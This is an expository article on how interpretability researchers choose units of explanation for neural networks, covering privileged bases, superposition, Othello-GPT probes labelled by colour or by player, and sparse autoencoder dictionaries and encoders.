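# The choice of concept basis in neural network interpretability

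## Why a neural network has no given set of parts

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by, its weights, come from training: an optimisation procedure nudges them, over a great many examples, until the outputs are good. No programmer writes the intermediate steps, so no programmer can list what the steps are for. Interpretability research tries to work that out after the fact, and anyone who attempts it has to decide what the pieces of the explanation will be. That choice of units is the concept basis of the description. (The word "basis" comes from linear algebra, where it means a set of axes, but some of the units that researchers use are not axes at all.)

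The obvious candidates for a network's parts come from the way engineers build it. A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights (a matrix), and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common one is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The list a layer produces for one input is the layer's activation, and each position in the list is a neuron. If the list has 768 entries, the activation is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and each neuron is one axis of that space.

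*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the transformer, the design that language models use, as follows. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and two kinds of module read from it and add to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are pairs of weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them, work on each position separately. Because modules only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the initial token vector plus the sum of everything the modules have added so far. The computation graph, which shows each operation as a node and each flow of numbers as an arrow, describes the network exactly but explains very little.

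### Turning the axes

Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons and feeds a single output, with no nonlinearity. A picture of a dog gives the activation (5, 0) and a picture of a cat gives (0, 5). The outgoing weights are (2, 1), so the output is 10 for the dog and 5 for the cat. The first neuron might seem to be a dog neuron, since it is active for the dog and not for the cat.

Rotating the hidden layer by about 53 degrees makes the new first neuron 0.6 times the old first minus 0.8 times the old second, and the new second neuron 0.8 times the old first plus 0.6 times the old second. The dog becomes (3, 4) and the cat becomes (−4, 3). Rotating the outgoing weights in the same way gives (0.4, 2.2). The dog's output is still 0.4 × 3 + 2.2 × 4 = 10, and the cat's is still 0.4 × (−4) + 2.2 × 3 = 5. Every other input also gives the same output as before. We can build the rotation into the weights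 that feed the hidden layer, so the second network is an ordinary network of the same size. In this network, both neurons respond to both animals.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the general case using a two-layer linear network. The network computes $W_2W_1x$, which equals $W_2O^{-1}OW_1x$ for any rotation $O$. The rotation changes the hidden activation from $W_1x$ to $OW_1x$ but leaves the function unchanged, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can identify the dog neuron's axis as the meaningful one.

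A nonlinearity removes this freedom. If each hidden neuron has a ReLU, the original network's outputs stay the same, since no activation is negative. In the rotated network, the ReLU changes the cat's (−4, 3) to (0, 3), which raises its output from 5 to 6.6. New outgoing weights of about 1.11 and 1.67 would correct the outputs for the cat and the dog separately, but not for a picture containing both. That picture has activations (5, 5) and output 15 in the original network. Rotation changes the activations to (−1, 7), the ReLU changes those to (0, 7), and the new weights give an output of about 11.7. No pair of outgoing weights gives the correct output for all three pictures. The ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so the choice of coordinates matters.

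*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a coordinate system a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture makes its axes special. The paper adds that features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, need not line up with those axes, and that a privileged basis only makes it sensible to ask whether they do.

Trained networks show this effect. Brown and colleagues took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to one layer just before its nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it. The later layers could not undo the rotation. When they rotated and froze layer after layer, the error grew about as much as if those layers had kept random weights. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports an experiment in which the nonlinearity acted along axes other than the neurons.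 After training, the activations lined up with those axes instead of the neurons. So when activations align with neurons, it is because the designer chose to apply the nonlinearity along them.

That doesn't make the neurons of a trained network the one correct set of parts. Brown and colleagues also compared networks that differed only in their random starting point. Even after the best possible reordering, neurons in one network only loosely matched those in another, and making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match.

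### The residual stream

Modules in a transformer read the residual stream through one matrix and write to it through another, and no nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one at a time. The two-neuron argument therefore implies that its axes should be arbitrary. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with four-bit numbers, relies on this. It rotates the hidden states and folds the rotation into the neighbouring weights, which leaves the output unchanged.

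Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the claim on a transformer with 200 million weights. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix connected to the stream, and the loss barely changed. Yet in a typical layer of the unrotated baseline, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. Features lying in random directions would have spread those values thinly over all the coordinates. They ruled out the normalisation step as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these learned just as well. The remaining candidate was Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the update of each weight separately and so gives the stored coordinates a special role.

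They only tentatively identified Adam as the cause. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) strengthens the case that it is. Rotating the starting weights only rotates the solution under plain gradient descent, but under Adam, two transformers that start as rotated copies of each other diverge from the first training step.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether these training marks carry any meaning in 12 language models. They matched every unit of a second model to the single best-correlated axis of the first, then repeated the matching after randomly rotating the first model's axes. The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones. The native axes did better in all 12 pairs, and also when the targets were human brain responses or linguistic features.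 However, they did much worse than the best rotation the researchers could find. The gap of 0.02 is real but small, and it gives little reason to use single coordinates of the stream as units of explanation.

The stream does have one set of directions that can't be rotated freely, the ones the final layer uses to score each possible next token. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer transformers from different random seeds and found that two of them had matching read-out directions but represented concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, no closer than expected by chance.

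### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

A feature that doesn't correspond to a single neuron may still correspond to a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a representation linear when each feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. Well-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

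A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. It can represent more than two features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose five features point outwards from a centre, evenly spaced 72 degrees apart. When one is active at strength 1, reading along the two nearest directions gives 0.31 instead of 0, and reading along the two far ones gives −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU leaves only the true feature, at 0.69. The scheme fails when two features 144 degrees apart are active together, because they cancel each other's readings and the feature between them falsely appears active. It is therefore useful only if features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

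Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained a model to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the model represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, but they interfered with one another. In such a representation every neuron helps represent several features, which would explain why neurons in language models so often respond to unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

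Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but for large models it is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove it, and cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store features as directions. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes the weak claim that some or many features are directions from the strong claim that all or nearly all are. There is plenty of evidence for the weak claim. Researchers have found many directions that track a property of the input and change the model's behaviour when added or removed. But more examples of this kind add little support for the strong claim,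 because a method that looks for directions can't find features stored in other ways.

The essay's main argument against the strong claim is that a system can know something without storing it in any one place. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a deep search through possible continuations, without any internal variable that holds the reasons. Even a direction that does exist may mean nothing outside the program, like the counter in a loop. One reply to the essay accepts the distinction but doubts that anyone can test it yet, since current methods can't distinguish "the strong claim is false" from "the strong claim is true, but people can't understand many of the features". That seems right, so the choice of directions as units rests partly on convenience.

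### Allowing every change of coordinates

In the essay *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, John Wentworth goes beyond rotations and asks what would be left if researchers allowed every smooth, reversible change of coordinates, including curved ones. A layer is a function $f$ from one activation to the next. If the reversible maps $\phi$ and $\psi$ change the coordinates of those two activations, the layer becomes $\psi \circ f \circ \phi^{-1}$. When every layer is rewritten to match the new coordinates, the network as a whole behaves as before. On this view, a trustworthy interpretation should still hold after the change.

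Very little about a layer stays the same under every change of coordinates. Near any one input, a layer is approximately a matrix of slopes, and a change of coordinates can multiply that matrix on the left and right by any invertible matrices. Only the matrix's rank is always preserved. If a layer takes 512 numbers to 512 numbers but passes everything through a summary of 22, that bottleneck is there in any coordinates. More is preserved when the function is considered over all its inputs instead of near just one. Wentworth gives the example of a function on the numbers 1 to 5 that sends three of them to one value and two to another. No relabelling turns it into a function that splits them four and one. For continuous activations, the corresponding property is topological, such as whether the set of activations that lead to a given result forms a line, a circle or a knot.

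Sparsity, the property that only a few units matter at a time, is not on the list. With full freedom to choose coordinates, it is always possible to make the layers sparse, so finding sparse coordinates gives no information about the network. This is a problem for a field that often takes sparsity as the sign of a good description. Wentworth concludes that full freedom is too much and some further restriction is needed, since low-rank summaries might unlock a bit less than half of interpretability and topology a little more.

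The data could supply a preferred basis. Words have an order and pixels have neighbours, and an arbitrary change of coordinates would destroy this structure. Wentworth worries that relying on it substitutes the researcher's knowledge for the network's. A commenter objected that the first linear layer scrambles the data's coordinates, but accepted the correction that convolutional layers cannot mix distant parts of an image and transformers keep token positions separate. The objection still holds for the neurons within each position.

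Wentworth's main hope for narrowing the choice of coordinates is the random weights from which training starts. If a tiny change to the weights preserves the network's behaviour but completely changes which coordinates look sparse, those coordinates are not robust and could be excluded. The objection is that initial weights usually come from a distribution that is the same in every direction and so favours no axes. Wentworth replies that the same rotation of the weights must apply to all inputs, which is already a restriction when the coordinates can be curved.

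Wentworth expects the training process mostly to reproduce the same sensitivity test. The work on Adam shows that an optimiser can itself favour certain axes, but the models with rotations inserted into them suggest that the network can work without those axes.

The remaining consideration is architecture, where the replies object most strongly. The ReLU privileges the neurons, as the cat picture showed. Wentworth answers that it privileges them only over alternatives reached by rotations and other linear changes of coordinates, and no longer does so once nonlinear changes are allowed. A later commenter proposes allowing only changes that let the layers still be written as a neural network. Under that rule, a ReLU network's neurons are fixed up to reordering and rescaling, except in degenerate networks that could be expressed with fewer weights. The exception may matter, because people can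 prune trained networks heavily, which suggests that training pushes networks towards degeneracy.

Of the four, the architectural rule looks the easiest to defend, since the object of study is this network and not every function equivalent to it. But the rule selects the neurons, and superposition is a reason to doubt that neurons are the parts anyone wants. Statisticians have met a similar problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite proofs that, without additional structure, no method can recover hidden variables from unlabelled data alone.

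### Changing a part to see what happens

Researchers can also study a network more directly by intervening on it. Ablation removes or weakens a part of the network, often by setting its value to zero or to its average. Patching replaces the part's value with the one it takes on another input. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the indirect effect, which both methods measure, as a score of the output in a normal run minus the same score after the intervention.

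Both tools need a unit to act on, and the two-neuron network (without the ReLU) shows how much hangs on that. These are the outputs for the dog picture:

| Intervention | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Set first neuron to 0 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Set second neuron to 0 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Patch first neuron from the cat picture | 0 | 7.2 |

The two networks compute the same function, but the first neuron produces the whole response to dogs in one, while the second produces most of it in the other. Both sets of measurements are correct because they measure the effects of different changes. Joshi and colleagues take a similar view: an intervention supports the claim that changing a part changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that the part is *the* mechanism. When researchers ablate one attention head, others sometimes compensate, which can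 hide the effect.

Cost differs from unit to unit as well. A network has finitely many neurons and heads, so a patient researcher can test each in turn. Directions are infinite in number, and finding a good one means fitting new coefficients that were never part of the network, which lets the fitting procedure influence the answer. The main choices are these:

- A whole layer or module is quick to test, but it lumps together everything that happens there.
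- A neuron comes with the network and needs no fitting, though it often responds to several unrelated things.
- An attention head shows how information moves between positions, and its output is itself a vector with many possible roles.
- A direction, or a subspace made of several, can carry a feature that is spread over many neurons.
- A latent is one entry in a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns, so that a few entries at a time rebuild each activation.
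- A manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which some quantity varies, such as the day of the week.
- A variable of a proposed algorithm is something the researcher thinks up first and then looks for inside the network.
- A parameter component is a piece of the weights, one of several that add up to the whole.

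## Othello-GPT: board squares labelled by colour or by player

Othello is a game for two players on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs fill the centre squares at the start, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then flip. A filled square can change colour many times but never becomes empty.

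In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data did not state the rules, that there was a board, or which squares are next to each other. The model's top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

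Othello-GPT had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%. Since the legal moves depend on the position of the discs, the network presumably tracks the board in some form. Researchers know the true board at every move, so they can check any guess about how the network represents it.

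### Probes for black, white and empty

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from the activations of a fixed network. To build one for Othello-GPT, a researcher runs the network on many games and records the residual stream after a chosen layer. The rules determine the true state of each square at each move. The researcher trains the probe to predict that state from the recorded activations, then tests it on unseen positions.

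A linear probe multiplies the activation by a table of weights to get one score for each possible state of a square, then predicts the state with the highest score. Each score corresponds to a direction in activation space, so with three states and 64 squares the whole board takes 192 directions. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer with a ReLU between the activation and the scores, so each score can combine several directions.

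Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. Their linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while their nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way. This looked like a counterexample to the idea that networks store features as directions.

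### The board from the mover's side

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels mine, yours and empty, but never got above about 75% with colour labels.

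A little algebra explains the gap. For an occupied square, let $m = +1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p = +1$ if black is to move and $-1$ if white is. The colour, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then the product $c = m \cdot p$:

| To move | Disc belongs to | $p$ | $m$ | $c = m \cdot p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
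| Black | Opponent | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Player to move | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the activations carry $m$ and $p$ along two separate directions. A linear probe can then compute $am + bp + d$ for any fixed numbers $a$, $b$ and $d$. The probe gets the colour right only if this sum is positive in the first and last rows and negative in the two middle rows. The first and last rows require $a + b + d > 0$ and $-a - b + d > 0$, and adding these gives $d > 0$. Adding the conditions for the middle rows gives $d < 0$, so no choice of $a$, $b$ and $d$ works for all four rows.

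A linear probe can't get partway by learning a correlation either. If $m$ and $p$ are independent and each is positive half the time, then $c$ has no correlation with either of them. (A straight line can still put three of the four rows on the correct side. But the usual training loss is lowest when $a$, $b$ and $d$ are all zero, so the probe ends up guessing.)

Averaged over a game, about 34 of the 64 squares are occupied. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of the rest would therefore be right on 47% of squares plus half of the other 53%, or about 73%. This is close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

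A nonlinear probe escapes the problem because it can do the multiplication itself. For values of $\pm 1$,

$$m \cdot p = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m - p) - 1,$$

so two hidden units are enough for one square. The high score of the nonlinear colour probe therefore doesn't require the network to represent colour anywhere. It only requires ownership and turn, with the probe supplying the last step.

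In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the obvious labels, because the network predicts moves for each player in turn and these labels make the rule for a legal move the same for both. A network that used black and white would have to learn every pattern twice, once for each colour. Researchers tried black and white first because those are the colours people see on the board, which made a simple representation look complicated.

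If a failed linear probe can always be explained by wrong labels, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against linear representation. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron can be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and Newton's law uses squared distance. With enough freedom to choose labels, a researcher could make almost anything linear, so new labels need evidence other than the probe score they were chosen to improve.

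Nanda and colleagues found attention heads in Othello-GPT that read only one player's moves, switching between the odd and even positions in the move list as the turn changes. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) sorted the heads of a similar network by what they read. In the third and fourth layers, nearly all of them followed either the current player's moves or the opponent's. This result, which did not rely on a probe, fits labelling squares by player much better than labelling them by colour.

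### What a probe score has to beat

An accuracy of 75% is only modestly better than a probe can achieve without a trained network. A probe that always answered "empty" would be right about half the time. Li and colleagues used a stricter baseline, a copy of the network with random weights, which still passes on some information about the moves. Linear colour probes on that copy were wrong 27% to 29% of the time, so training the network had improved their accuracy by only five to seven percentage points.

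Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, went back to both sets of labels in October 2026 with a baseline that leaves the network out altogether. The *floor* is the best score that ordinary classifiers can reach from a simple description of the input. For Othello, the richest description recorded whether anyone had played on a square, which player it was, and how many moves ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped. The *ceiling* is the best score possible from the full input, and here it is exactly 1, because the list of moves determines the board. The *headroom* is the distance between the two, and Garg reports how much of it a probe recovers:

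$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | −30% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear colour probe does worse than a classifier that has never seen the network and ignores flips. The relative probe recovers nearly everything that flips add. (Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, so the 45% for the nonlinear colour probe is probably too low.)

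The classifiers behind that floor could be nonlinear, which arguably makes the comparison unfair to the linear colour probe. Garg also ran a version in which everything was linear. From disc placement alone, a linear probe predicted colour with 76.8% accuracy. Adding the network's 512 activation values to its input left accuracy at 76.7%, so a linear readout of colour gets no information about flips from these activations. With the relative labels, the same addition raised accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9%.

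The result depends on what the description includes. If the floor used only the move number and the square's position (0.62), the same linear colour probe would appear to recover a third of the headroom. Garg also applied floors to probes on language models, with mixed results. Llama-2 probes for a place's location score well above a floor based on the spelling of its name. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status score 0.94 to 0.98, but a floor that uses only word patterns in the conversations scores 0.92 to 0.98.

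### Editing the board

Even a probe that beats its baseline shows only that information is present. To test whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output changed for one square, then ran the rest of the network. They compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and extra moves as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach.

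Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single probe direction to the residual stream at each layer. Adding a square's "mine" or "yours" direction cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding its "empty" direction cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

The two methods work about equally well, so successful editing doesn't favour either set of labels. At any given move, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse, depending on whose turn it is. The "mine" and "yours" labels are simpler because one fixed direction per square works whoever is to move, whereas a direction for "black" would have to reverse at every turn.

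Hazineh and colleagues found that editing can fail even where a probe is accurate. They trained a one-layer network whose predicted moves were legal about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from it with roughly 90% accuracy, but editing that board had little effect on its moves. In their eight-layer network, edits worked in the middle layers but had no effect in the last two, where probe accuracy was near its peak. By those layers the network has probably already used the board information, which stays in the residual stream because nothing erases it.

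The network's use of its board representation also varies over the course of a game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few empty squares are left, most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to predict them with a shortcut. Yet editing the represented board still changed the predictions in these late positions, which suggests that the network has more than one way to predict legal moves.

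In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes that separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no opposing discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make. They leave to future work whether pushing activations along these directions would produce illegal moves. Researchers can read these variables from the activations, but there is no evidence yet that the network uses them.

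### The same network in other units

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on variants of Othello with different rules, including one that removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Linear probes for the relative labels (mine, yours and empty) worked on all of them. In networks that learned two games at once, probe directions from one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions. When the second game was ordinary Othello with scrambled move names, the two sets of directions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03. A single rotation at each layer raised the average to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment.

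That last baseline is a reason for caution when comparing networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5, Llama-2 and Mistral. When trained on the full set of synthetic games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard also aligned the internal representations of pairs of models trained on only 20,000 games, and found similarities of roughly 70% to 97%. On synthetic games, about a quarter to a third or more of these models' predictions were illegal, so their similarity is weak evidence that they represent the board accurately. Yuan and Søgaard don't compare colour labels with relative ones.

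Even with the right labels, 192 separate directions may not be the best description, because they treat "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" as unrelated facts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) gives each square a vector $r_s$ and each of the three labels a vector $f_c$. The probe turns the activation into a matrix $B$ and scores each pair of square and label as $r_s^\top B f_c$. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, it reached 99% accuracy using 58% as many parameters as the linear probes. A generic compression of the same size reached 85%. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the learned vectors were also its neighbours on the board, well above the figure for the control probes.

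Edits based on this description also worked. But Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network stores squares and owners separately. When their probe uses 64 numbers per square, it is the old set of directions written another way, so researchers can't use edits to distinguish the two descriptions.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each MLP neuron's activation with a decision tree, using the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board for each prediction. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained over 70% of the variation in activation. Many of these neurons respond when a particular line of discs makes a particular move legal.

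To test this, Singh and colleagues picked two lines of discs that could each make the same move legal, and set the neurons that matched one of them to zero. With squares near the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where the matching line made it legal, compared with 8% where the other line did. The neurons clearly matter for the patterns that their trees describe. But the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the positions where the matching line made it legal, so other parts of the network must contribute.

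The description of neurons also relies on the earlier description of directions, because the decision trees test whether squares are mine, yours or empty, as well as which square was just played and which discs just flipped. The neurons describe some of the rules that the network applies to the board it tracks, which the directions describe. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no short description in these terms.

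## Sparse dictionaries learned from language model activations

Researchers who study Othello-GPT know the rules of Othello, so they can guess what the network tracks and train probes for it. Language models process text about almost everything, and nobody has a list of features to probe for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which doesn't need such a list, is a small second network that researchers train, without labels, to rebuild a language model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary at a time. After training, researchers work out what each entry, or latent, responds to by reading the passages that activate it most strongly or by asking another language model to describe them.

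### Rebuilding an activation from a few latents

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard equations. For an activation $x$,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder $f$ computes a strength for every latent. The function $\sigma$ rules out negative strengths and sets most of the rest to zero. Each latent also has a direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ to get the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

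$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. $S$ penalizes descriptions that aren't sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Some designs add $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ to revive "dead" latents, which no longer activate on any input.

Most SAEs have many more latents than the activation has dimensions, to make room for features in superposition, so reconstruction error alone doesn't determine which latents should be active. In the earlier superposition example, five directions are spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. An activation of length 1 along one of them can be described with zero error either as 1 times that direction or as 1.618 times the sum of the two neighbouring directions. The sparsity penalty is lower for the first description, which has one active latent instead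 of two and a total strength of 1 instead of 3.24.

If a network stores rarely active features along overlapping directions, the sparsest description of its activations has a good chance of using those features. But by Wentworth's argument about sparse coordinates, finding a sparse description doesn't confirm that the network stores features this way.

SAE designs differ mainly in the activation function $\sigma$. The original design uses a ReLU and penalises the sum of the strengths. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths on each input. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets any strength below it to zero.

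### Small dictionaries and large ones

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching.

An SAE's output is a sum over latents, so a latent from a large SAE is easy to add to a small one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information the small SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information already there and should replace old latents instead. Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In GPT-2 Small, adding a latent usually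 helped if its direction had a similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller SAE. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, the best cut-off was 0.4.

Researchers trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the unmatched latents to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. Doing the same at each later doubling, up to 12,288 latents, also reduced the error. The error still fell from 1.21 to 1.14 between the SAEs with 49,152 and 98,304 latents, which had about the same number of latents active per input.

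The other latents in a larger SAE represent information that the smaller one already represents. Often several narrow latents replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues (2023), in which a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, was replaced by separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. But some latents in the larger SAEs closely resembled several latents in a smaller one, as though the larger dictionary had combined them. The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations because one latent for "blue square" incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for "blue" and "square".

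To see whether they could take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. For a latent that responds to Albert Einstein, it used meta-latents that respond to scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model was given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and picked the latent's own description out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

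Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of large SAEs are often not atomic. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which fits the idea that large dictionaries combine the entries of small ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary with the same bias toward combinations, so there is no more reason to think its latents are atomic. The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger because it comes from a measured drop in error.

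### What each encoder can pick out

Like dictionary size, the choice of encoder affects the result. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the encoder limits which concepts a latent can represent. The paper examines each latent's receptive field, the set of activations for which the latent's strength is above zero.

With a ReLU encoder, a latent is active when $w \cdot x + b > 0$, which holds for the points on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU only moves the boundary. A latent of either kind can therefore be specific to a concept only if that concept is linearly separable from everything else.

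A TopK latent is active when its score is among the $k$ highest. If the encoder has no constant terms, doubling the activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so which latents are active depends only on the activation's direction. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, so using it amounts to assuming that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions.

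Suppose three concepts lie on a line, at −3, 1 and 3. A ReLU latent can pick out the concept at 3 by responding to everything above 2. But any half-line that includes 1 also includes either −3 or 3, so no ReLU latent can respond to the middle concept alone. The middle concept is also hard to isolate with TopK, because 1 and 3 lie in the same direction from zero.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder, SpaDE, that uses distance instead. Each latent $i$ has a prototype $W_i$, which is a point in activation space, and the strengths are

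$$f(x) = \text{Sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d(x, W)), \qquad d(x, W)_i = \lVert x - W_i \rVert^2.$$

Sparsemax maps a list of scores to the closest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, often setting most of them to exactly zero. With prototypes at −3, 1 and 3 and $\lambda = 1$, an input of 1.2 activates only the middle latent. An input of 2, halfway between the prototypes at 1 and 3, activates both of their latents at strength 0.5.

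The encoders were compared on two artificial datasets. The first consisted of clusters of points in a plane, and some clusters could not be separated from the rest by a straight line. The measure was the F1 score, which is 1 when a latent responds to every point in a cluster and to nothing else. The second dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with between 6 and 126 dimensions each.

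| Encoder | Best F1 on the cluster no line separates | Clusters with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | At most 0.5 | Used more latents for larger clusters |
| TopK | Mediocre, as on the separable cluster | Large errors wherever a cluster had more dimensions than $k$ |
| SpaDE | 1.0 | Used more latents for larger clusters |

In more realistic tests, SpaDE had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly in a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In the image model DINOv2, SpaDE had the most specific latents for all ten object classes tested, including perfectly specific ones for tench (a fish) and petrol pumps.

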